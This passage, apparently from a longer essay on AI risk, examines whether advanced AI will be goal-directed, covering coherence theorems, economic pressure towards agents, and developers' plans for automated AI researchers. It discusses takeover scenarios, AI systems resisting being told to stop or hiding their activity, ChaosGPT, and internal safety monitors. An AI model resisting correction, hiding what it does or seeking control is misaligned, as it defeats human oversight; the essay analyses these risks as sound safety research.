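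Her gap appears to expose her to a money pump. She starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This leaves her no worse off, since she didn't prefer the egg to the album.

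He also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can plan ahead, and has no circular preferences. Say that it passes up A in order to reach a choice between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A. The policy could force a bad choice on it only by ruling out B, for being worse than A, when C was worse still. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would never have passed up A. An agent of this kind has goals and avoids these losses, and yet it does not maximise expected utility. (If we let whole histories count as outcomes, Shah's recipe will still produce a utility function for its behaviour. Thornley is talking about its preferences between things like eggs and albums.)

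A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title unfair. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no ranked voting system can meet a certain short list of conditions. The commenter said that, by Thornley's reasoning, one could claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition of "coherence theorem", and that nothing meets it. The commenter has a point about the title, but people who apply Arrow's theorem can check its assumptions against a real voting system. Anyone who applies a coherence argument to AI likewise has to give a reason to expect the AI's preferences to be complete. That the AI has to choose something is not a good reason, because an agent with a preferential gap can choose arbitrarily.

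### Whether an advanced AI would remove its inconsistencies

Even a valid money pump shows only that a system could lose something. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether we should expect advanced AI to be immune to such losses. He divides the argument into three premises and rejects them all: that a money pump supports each of the four conditions, that advanced AI will not be open to money pumps, and that knowing that an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

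He rejects the last for Shah's reason, that any behaviour can count as maximising. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour, and he finds the gap at continuity. An agent that breaks the continuity condition might pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of some dreaded outcome, and also pay a cent to avoid a 1% risk or any smaller one. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent loses money.

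His case against the second premise is more practical. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. A supplier could in principle exploit this cycle, as the dealer did with the fruit. Boards still vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because the advantages of voting outweigh the danger.

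To exploit an AI in this way, somebody would have to know its preferences and be able to supply the things it wants to trade. Lying to it would often be easier, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against fraud. Becoming consistent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. And if a system describes the world in fine detail, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any machine could perform. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

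He does accept that the danger of exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. How close they will come is a separate question. He also suggests that whether advanced AI will be goal-directed in a looser sense, and which goals it will have, may matter more than whether it maximises expected utility.

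### Pressure towards consistency

Grace had reached a similar position two years earlier in her essay for AI Impacts, which treats coherence as a pressure towards having goals rather than proof that an AI will have them. She mainly adds an explanation of why this pressure might change behaviour even though every behaviour is consistent with some utility function.

She asks the reader to imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something, so we expect their car to drive off eventually. Similarly, Shah's recipe can make anything a system does count as rational, but the system may still contain conflicting preferences that give it or its makers a reason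 to alter it.

Another of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. If the program contains something like a preference for saving the user's money but weighs it differently in each comparison, it has a reason to settle on one weight, even though one could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence above all others.

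An inconsistent system might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or more consistent systems might drive it out of the market. Grace expects such corrections to usually make a system more goal-directed, because inconsistency is wasteful. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans will get less done than one that sticks to a single plan. She also expects a corrected system to usually resemble the old one. For example, a program that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is likely to settle on about twelve, and very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of red and blue balls.

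A system could correct itself only if it could detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. As AI Impacts notes, the likely loss would also have to be big enough to bother about, and the system would have to see it as a loss. This last condition may not be met. The fruit trader has lost three cents, but through three swaps that she considered improvements, so she could conclude either that her preferences are faulty or that the money was well spent.

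Corrections can also fail. Grace later gave the example of an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Now it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears, and still prefers pears to apples. Its preferences still form a circle, so it is as inconsistent as before. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful corrections, but she isn't sure.

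The human record suggests that the pressure towards consistent choices can be weak. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture, many people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which they violate the independence condition. Grace doesn't put much weight on this comparison, because engineers can sometimes achieve quickly what took evolution a very long time. A lot may depend on how advanced AI is developed. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself would be likely to end up as a utility maximiser. In an economy of many weaker systems that build one another's successors, the demand for trustworthy and reliable products might matter more and could favour less agency.

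Ngo's worry about real-world coherence also came up in the discussion of Grace's essay, where one critic compared utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are exactly defined within the game, and one could prove theorems about them. Real people can also be more or less healthy, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not get far. In the critic's view, nobody yet knows what it means for a real system's internal preferences to be consistent or inconsistent, so it is hard to assess the claim that they will become more consistent.

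Grace and Shah turned out to disagree less than their essays suggested. Grace had assumed that coherence arguments apply only to systems that already have goals to some degree. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for such systems, though neither of them knew how strong the effect would be. But he denied that intelligence alone makes a system even slightly goal-directed. The pressure Grace describes might turn a weakly goal-directed AI into a strongly goal-directed one, but by her account it probably does not act on a system with no goals.

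### Training in place of a theorem

In the 2026 exchange under Shah's essay, the participant who defended the original argument thought Shah had missed how it works in practice. One can invent a preference for histories in which somebody trades fruit in circles, but training that scores later outcomes would, in the participant's phrase, "crush out" such preferences. Natural selection has the same effect, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

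This is a good reason not to expect a superintelligent twitching robot, but it is a different argument from the one about rationality. If a company trains a program to trade fruit and scores it on the value of the cash and fruit it holds at the end of the day, a program that goes round the circle once ends the day three cents down and scores lower than one that keeps its apple. Training then weakens the habit of going round the circle. If the company instead scores the program only on how politely it answers each offer, a program that loses three cents on every round scores as well as an equally polite one that loses nothing, and the habit can survive.

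The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds in both companies, which differ in what they chose to score. So anyone who relies on this reply has to show that developers will train advanced AI on later outcomes, and that such training produces systems that not only score well in training but also care about outcomes in new circumstances. Both are engineering claims that evidence could support or undermine. Someone could avoid having to show either by defining a coherent system as one that is effective at bringing about future outcomes, but goal-directedness would then follow only because the definition already includes it.

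### What the mathematics establishes

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions exactly when some utility function describes them. It does not show that an AI will have preferences, that they will meet the conditions, or that they will concern the world rather than the AI's own movements. Money pump arguments show that some agents with preferences can end up worse off by their own standards if someone offers them the right trades and they have no policy of refusing.

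Mathematicians have proved results closer to the standard argument by assuming more. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares showed that an optimal agent will use up the resources in a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where humans live, assuming that extra resources let it achieve strictly higher utility. This assumption holds for an agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, but not for the twitching robot, which has no use for extra resources.

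Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, assumed in his model that the agent's reward function, which fixes how much each situation is worth to it, is drawn at random. He proved that for most such functions, the best policy for a sufficiently far-sighted agent tends to lead towards situations that keep more final outcomes within reach. The twitching robot is an exception because its reward function is very unusual. Turner acknowledged that people do not choose reward functions at random, but thought that this did not matter much and that we could still learn a lot from the result about the underlying pressures. He may be right, but to apply the theorem to an actual AI system, we have to study its training to find out whether the resulting goals resemble random draws.

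## Whether usefulness will bring goal-directed AI

A retail chain's revenue system might be worth more to it than its umbrella adviser. To benefit from the adviser, somebody at head office has to realise that umbrella prices matter, ask about them, and have the shops change their labels. The company can instead tell the revenue system what result it wants and leave the rest to the machine. Grace argues that goal-directed AI would sell because it spares people the planning as well as the work.

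Carlsmith gives this reason the most weight. It concerns what buyers want, so it depends on how much they value the planning and on what can go wrong when a machine does it.

### Handing over decisions

Although Shah rejected the argument from rationality, he thinks economic efficiency will probably lead people to build goal-directed AI by default. The simplest argument for this is that people have goals and build AI to help reach them, so they will build AI that pursues goals too. Shah objects that this shows only that the person and the AI together must be goal-directed. For example, a driver can use a route planner to get to the airport even though the planner itself has no goal of getting anybody there.

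Shah concedes that if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the person probably does best by delegating most or all of the decisions, and the AI by itself could then look mostly goal-directed. But even a small remaining role for the person might matter. Suppose a person decides each morning what the AI should do that day, and the AI plans how to do it but never plans beyond that day. A factory run this way could follow a five-year strategy even though only its manager planned past the end of the day. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, and he thinks very powerful planning over a single day probably wouldn't be.

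The manager may also change her mind. In the discussion under his essay, Shah described an assistant that works towards goal X because he does, and switches to goal Y when he switches. He sees it as directed at whatever his goal is, but expects it to lack some of the reasons for dangerous behaviour that instrumental convergence gives a system with its own goal. For instance, the assistant has no reason to stop people from replacing X, as a system with X as its own goal would. Customers would also prefer the assistant, because a retailer that decides to put profit ahead of revenue has no use for software that keeps pursuing revenue. Demand therefore favours AI that adopts and drops objectives on request, whereas the standard argument is about systems that would resist dropping them.

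However, people may not keep even a small role for long. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* describes a case where someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include money, energy and the AI itself. The AI may be the most effective of them, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, just by ranking the plans accurately. Its owner could still refuse, but only by knowingly choosing a lower-ranked plan.

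### Solutions that people would miss

Shah's other efficiency argument is that a system with a goal can find ways of reaching it that nobody has thought of. His example is move 37, an unexpected move that AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. If people had written out the steps for AlphaGo to follow, it could not have been more inventive than they were. Shah writes that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for AI systems to exceed human performance.

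He considers this a good argument, but thinks the dangers of goal-directed systems make it worth looking for other methods. For example, an AI might learn how people reason and then reason in the same way for much longer than a person could. Whether such designs would work is a separate question. AlphaGo also shows that inventiveness doesn't require distant goals, since it found move 37 by looking for a way to win one game.

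### Why agents might outperform tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the most detailed case that users will prefer agents. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that even very capable AI could remain tool AI. Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents because tools act more slowly and learn less well.

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the more one step of a process speeds up, the more the other steps determine how long the whole process takes. Suppose a bank takes 60 minutes to approve a loan: 50 for software to do the analysis and 10 for a clerk to check the result. Removing the clerk would cut the time to 50 minutes, a modest saving for the loss of a safeguard. Now suppose better software does the analysis in half a minute. The process takes 10.5 minutes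 with the clerk and half a minute without, so removing the clerk makes it 21 times as fast. Improving the software has made removing the clerk proportionally more useful, even though the clerk works as fast as before.

The person may also stop adding anything. In advanced chess, people compete in partnership with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs and won by choosing well among the moves they suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. Chess favours his argument because the rules fix exactly what counts as winning, whereas a clerk who checks loans may also notice that the bank's scoring formula no longer measures what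 the bank cares about.

Branwen's other examples include high-frequency trading, where firms compete over tiny fractions of a second and cannot wait for a person. One reader who works in that industry replied that it runs some of the most autonomous AI in use, but that firms tightly constrain what these systems may do. The reader also pointed out that there are many possibilities between software that only gives advice and software that acts with full autonomy, and more between full autonomy and maximising a utility function over the whole world.

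Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that chooses its own data learns faster. Suppose we want to find the melting point of a new material to within one degree, and know only that it lies between 0 and 1,024 degrees. If we fix the list of measurements in advance, we need about a thousand, one at each degree. If each measurement can depend on the last, we can start at 512, see whether the material has melted, discard half the range, and repeat. Ten measurements are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, shrinking the error to a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε measurements if we fix the list in advance and about log₂(1/ε) if we choose each one as we go. Branwen cites a result of this form for a toy problem in machine learning.

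He argues that the same advantage appears when an AI decides which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, or which experiment to run next. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and could explore positions not found in human games.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better by taking other actions when they would help.

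The proof compares the best each system can do, but a buyer also cares about the worst. An agent can make every mistake a tool can make, plus others, because only the agent has access to the bank account. The argument about learning also uses "action" very broadly. An AI that chooses which photograph to study next performs an action in Branwen's sense, but doing so doesn't give it goals for the outside world. The reader from the trading industry thought nearly all of Branwen's examples of this kind could be adopted without much danger.

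Another critic thought that most of an AI's intelligence would keep coming from training very large models to predict fixed data, with agents as a specialised use of those models. If so, people could have the intelligence without the agency, but they could still add the agency later. A defender of Branwen's view recalled that in 2020 it took only a few weeks for somebody to connect OpenAI's text generator to a computer's command line and try to make it run by itself.

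Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He insists only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist, and he expects users to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

### People with good tools

Grace doubts that AI agents will always be far ahead of people, because people get better tools at the same time. An agent should therefore be compared with a person who has the best tools of the same date. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had an image generator.

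She lists three advantages the agent might still have. First, there may be no equivalent tool, for example if training always produces agents. Second, an agent can keep the final goal in view at every stage, whereas a tool that does one part of the job has no information about what the rest is for. Third, using one's own abilities is smoother than operating a device. For example, someone who can multiply quickly in her head will do it in the supermarket, where hardly anyone bothers to get out a calculator.

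Grace expects the smoothness to matter most for quick, unimportant tasks. When the same person chooses a mortgage, fetching a calculator adds only a few seconds to a decision that takes weeks, so mental arithmetic barely helps. By analogy, agents might dominate fast-moving negotiations while people with tools continue to do most advanced science.

Her argument is compatible with Branwen's about speed. In the loan example, the clerk's ten minutes matter because the rest of the process takes half a minute. If the bank were deciding whether to merge with a rival, and the lawyers needed six months, a week of human deliberation would add about 4% to the process. But the mortgage example assumes that the person understands the calculator's answer well enough to use it. If a tool proposes a merger for reasons that would take the board a year to follow, the board can either spend the year or approve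 the merger on trust, which is close to delegating the decision.

Grace also thinks that agents have a disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An agent with slightly wrong goals does slightly worse work. Even if an agent's goals are exactly right, its employer has to pay for supervision or accept a risk when nobody can verify them. This could lead employers to choose a person with a tool over an agent that is only a little better.

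### What happened when programmers got agents

Programming is a good test of how large the agents' advantage is, because many programmers have used both kinds of AI. Autocomplete is a tool that suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types, and she accepts or ignores them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments in which companies gave autocomplete to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

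Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, extended the comparison to agents, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output afterwards. Developers who used autocomplete made about 40% more commits (recorded bundles of changes). The increase was 140% when they also used agents that write code alongside them, and it reached 180% with agents that work alone on an assigned task.

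The advantage is much smaller by the end of the process. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Autocomplete raised them by about 10%, and agents working alongside the developer by about 20%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these cannot release software directly. The researchers found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but judging by ratings and downloads, people didn't spend more total time on new apps.

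The explanation that Demirer and colleagues offer is that people still have to review, test and finish what the AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. To see what this implies, suppose that the two count equally at some stage of production. Output is then

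Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount that the AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. While people still do the rest of the work, an endless supply of code is worth hardly more than twice the original amount.

This supports Grace's view that the advantage of agents can be modest. It also supports Branwen's view, because once the human stage is the bottleneck, a company gains most by automating that stage too. One company did much of this within a year. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from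 January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Part of that rise affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output, over the same months, of developers whose use did not change. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start, and the company paid for unlimited AI use, so most firms would probably see a smaller increase.

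The change in who checked the code is easier to see. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on a smaller share, about 21%, down from 39%. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, although that measure would miss slower damage. The company had set out to write more code, and to do so it also handed much of the supervision to AI.

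### How much autonomy buyers would choose

Grace's remaining objection is that buyers dislike single-minded systems and so will stop short of the most goal-directed ones. She notes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concludes that the most profitable system will probably achieve much of what its users want without too many side effects.

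Suppose, for example, that a company can buy an AI with low, medium or high autonomy. The figures are invented and in arbitrary units of money, and the losses to everyone include the buyer's own.

| Autonomy | Gain | Buyer's expected loss | Net gain for the buyer | Expected loss to everyone | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 16 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
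| High | 20 | 8 | 12 | 25 | −5 |

The buyer chooses medium autonomy because high autonomy would add 4 units to its gains but 6 to its expected losses. Low autonomy would be best for society as a whole. But at medium autonomy, 6 of the 8 units of loss fall on other people, and the buyer has no financial reason to count them. Grace reaches the same two conclusions without numbers, arguing that buyers will probably want less than the highest degree of agency but more than is good for society. If the law made buyers pay for all the harm their systems did, this buyer would choose low autonomy.

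The example leaves out competition. Suppose two rival firms face these choices, and a firm with a more autonomous system than its rival takes 5 units of business from it. If both choose medium, each gets 14. If one then moves to high, it gets 17 and its rival gets 9. If the rival also moves to high, each gets 12. Low autonomy earns a firm less than medium whatever the rival chooses, and high earns the most when the rival is at medium or high. Both firms therefore end up at high, where each gets less than if both had stayed at medium.

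It also assumes that the company knows what it stands to lose. If the company thinks the expected loss from high autonomy is 3 when it is really 8, it will expect a net gain of 17 and buy the most autonomous system. Some losses are hard to learn about from experience, because a system can work well for five years before it does something disastrous. Shah said in a discussion of his essay that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient, so AI without goals doesn't have to work quite as well to compete with it. But he added that people might still build the dangerous system because they underestimate the danger or are in a race.

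### How far companies trust agents so far

Companies are buying AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. According to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered it in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

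Chatbots, which are closer to tool AI, remain more common than agents. ITPro reports in *A striking finding this year is the gap* that 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about 20% for agents. It is also unclear whether the new systems are paying for themselves. Although 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as the year before.

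It is harder to establish how much freedom companies give their agents, because survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In a November 2026 study of large American companies by the business publication PYMNTS, 89% used agentic AI, but only 20% would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act independently. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) suggests that agents have more freedom. Of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed, 41% said that their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions, and 19% said that agents could sign and carry out contracts. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers that Pogorelec describes in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), over half said that their AI could act on its own.

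Most of this resembles the middle row of the table. Companies want to delegate, but with limits. A Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by the Russian business magazine Инк, found that companies were expanding their use of agents mainly in low-risk, repetitive work such as customer support. Their willingness to delegate can also fall. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares two monthly surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% did. Part of such a large drop in one month may be due to differences in who responded.

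In the EY survey, 55% of leaders named the reliability or judgement of agents among their three main obstacles, and 99% reported at least one problem in the past year, counting errors that somebody blocked in time. These companies are limiting their agents' autonomy because the agents aren't good enough yet, and better agents would remove that reason. Of the 6% of organisations that could monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, against 33% of the rest. EY warns that this is only a correlation, and EY sells advice on such matters. But the result fits the invented example, where if better controls cut the buyer's expected loss from high autonomy from 8 to 3, its net gain rises to 17 and it switches to high. Grace's stopping point is therefore likely to move as the technology improves, and the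 losses to other people may not shrink at the same rate.

### What the sales prove

A company that buys an agent wants work done with less supervision, but that isn't yet evidence that it wants a system with goals. Invoice software that follows a fixed checklist overnight is also an agent, and none of these surveys asked what the agents do when the checklist fails.

There is some reason to think buyers pay for software that does more than follow a checklist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI needs more initiative to complete longer tasks. Suppose unexpected obstacles turn up at random, once an hour on average, and software with a fixed checklist stops at the first one. It will finish about 37% of one-hour tasks (e⁻¹), but only about 0.03% of eight-hour tasks (e⁻⁸). To be worth leaving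 alone for a day, a system has to find ways around obstacles, and it can do so only if something in it distinguishes the ways that lead to the result from those that don't. Such a system is goal-directed in the modest sense that a company manager is, at least until the task is finished.

The sales therefore support the weakest form of the goals premise, that at least some capable AI systems will be goal-directed. They are weaker evidence against the world Grace sketched in 2022, in which demand is mostly for systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about. Chatbots are still more widely used than agents, and her world has plenty of mildly agentic systems too. The sales also give little support to the claim that buyers will demand goals that extend years ahead or persist after the system is told to stop. An afternoon's work doesn't require such goals, and a customer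 who wants to change the instructions tomorrow has a reason to avoid them. But customers can choose only among the systems developers offer, and a developer may want a more autonomous system for its own work than any customer has asked for.

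## Whether people will build goal-directed AI on purpose

Even if customers wanted only chatbots and nobody made money from agents, somebody might still build a goal-directed AI. A government might want a system that could plan cyberattacks, a company might want one for its own research, and a scientist might be curious whether it would work. Weak demand would undermine the argument from usefulness, which depends on what large numbers of buyers will pay for, but the argument from deliberate construction requires only one group that wants such a system and can build it, even at a loss.

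The argument that people will build goal-directed AI on purpose supports the weakest form of the premise well, which is that at least some capable AI systems will be goal-directed. It gives much less support to the stronger forms.

Some people who take the argument from rationality seriously still think that people's incentives to build goal-directed agents are a larger source of risk. One defender of the idea that advanced AI tends to become rational in pursuing goals wrote this in an online exchange with Shah.

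### Builders who don't need a profit

A commenter on one of Shah's essays pointed out that most people already choose to have children, who are intelligent agents they can't control, and thought the same drive would lead at least a few people to create an AI. Someone else replied that people have children because of biology and culture, not because they want to produce an agent. A third person admitted that they found an AI more appealing than a child, but they meant an AI without goals.

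A better-known case is from 2023, when programmers released free software that let OpenAI's GPT-4 work towards an objective by repeatedly choosing its own next step. An anonymous user of one such program, Auto-GPT, told it to destroy humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It looked up powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

ChaosGPT, which was told to destroy humanity, is evidence that somebody will give an AI even the worst goal without expecting to earn anything from it. But its creator could not have trained GPT-4, the model it ran on, and GPT-4 was too weak to carry out the instruction. The people who want such a system may not be able to build it. ChaosGPT is also a case of misuse, whereas the standard argument is about builders who mean no harm and get a system with bad goals anyway. So the more important evidence is what the companies with the most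 capable models are trying to build.

### What the developers are aiming for

OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says that, by its own measurements, it already has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

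People still direct much of the agents' work. High-level planning is a tiny fraction of what the agents write, and people decide which results to pursue. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a measure of how much of its research Claude leads. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, called "leads," the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

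A system at AL4 is probably goal-directed in the modest sense that a company manager is, because it has to decide for itself what to do when experiments fail. But the person instructing it chooses the goal, and the measure doesn't imply that the system would keep pursuing that goal after being told to stop.

AL5 would be a larger change. A system at that level would find a problem for itself, work out what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic is moving in that direction. Its *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that with enough computing power the trend points to a system that could design its own successor, though it calls this outcome "not inevitable". OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

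One commenter on the history of the debate thinks that these ambitions settle the matter. On this view, the case for catastrophe has always been about systems that can reshape the world on their own initiative, as humans can but better, and the leading companies are trying to build such systems. The case doesn't cover every AI system. For example, nobody worries about a hand-written program that controls an enemy soldier in a video game. The commenter sees today's models as by-products of the companies' efforts, so their harmlessness is evidence only that the companies haven't yet built what they are aiming for.

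This is a good answer to the complaint that the argument assumes goals, because anyone can check what companies say they want. But it also makes the argument very hard to test, because if every harmless model counts as unfinished, no model could count as evidence against it, however capable the model was. The commenter also still needs a reason to think that a system with the abilities companies want must have dangerous goals. The commenter argues that any such system would closely resemble an ideally rational agent, but that claim depends on the coherence arguments, which have gaps.

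### Whether a few such systems would be enough

If only some capable systems have goals, the others might be able to protect people from them. A participant in the discussion of Shah's essays argued that this protection might not last. Some people will be tempted to build agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and the most obvious way for everyone else to compete with those agents, or defend against them, is to build goal-directed agents too. If by then nobody knows how to give an agent the right goals, agents with the wrong ones will control the future. This argument doesn't rely on claims about rationality or consumer demand.

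Another participant rejected the middle step. Agents that are not primarily goal-directed could be good at defence, especially if they came first and could keep the others from gaining power. Some present-day safeguards work roughly like this. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action that an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that it examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to over 20,000. A monitor can do this by recognising suspicious actions, without having any plans for the world. (The figures don't tell us how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through.)

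Speed may be a problem for this kind of defence. A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. If an attack lasts minutes, a defender who waits for a person to choose the response may do worse than one who lets an AI choose it.

Counting systems can also mislead. Five of the 500 superhuman systems in the earlier example were goal-directed, but one design can run in many copies. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If one of the five ran in that many copies and each of the 495 tools ran on a single machine, the goal-directed systems would carry out most of the work. The share of computing power, money and access that goal-directed systems control matters more than their share of the designs.

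Even if goal-directed systems start with a small share of the world's resources, that share might grow. Suppose they control 1%, and the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's grows by 20% a year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 25 years, since 1.2²⁵ ≈ 95. But if people with good tools get rich just as fast, the share stays at 1%. And if people notice the trend in year five, when the share is about 2.5%, they have a good chance of stopping it, provided the systems haven't hidden what they are doing.

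Having many powerful AI systems that check one another may not be a permanent protection either. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argues that if a world controlled by a single actor is feasible at all, starting with many powerful actors would do little to prevent it. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and nobody has shown that one AI system could take control of a world full of well-defended rivals.

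The step from some AI being goal-directed to catastrophe is therefore much weaker when the goal-directed systems are marginal, like ChaosGPT. The developers' plans make it stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic want to use automated researchers on the most advanced models, in companies with enormous amounts of computing power, where a system with bad goals would be more dangerous than almost anywhere else.

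### A danger that people could decline

The deliberate construction argument also leaves room for hope, since people could choose to build AI without goals. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) suggests alternatives such as systems that follow human norms or a collection of services that keep one another in check. He has also suggested persuading AI researchers that goal-directed systems are dangerous, so that they choose not to build them.

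Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied to Shah that he was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed AI and the alternatives. He thought goal-directed agents have many safety problems but also advantages that might be hard to match with other kinds of AI. If he is right, a developer who declines to build them gives up those advantages, and has to decide whether to do so without knowing what other developers will do.

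How hard it is to get developers to slow down depends on what they want. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. Each gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing against a slower rival brings 5, racing is better whatever the other company does, so promises won't help, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a law, will. But racing alone may bring only 3, because the winner also has to live with its own unsafe AI. A company that expects its rival to slow down with probability p then gets 4p by slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) by racing. Slowing down is better if p is above two-thirds, so it is enough for the companies to be able to trust each other.

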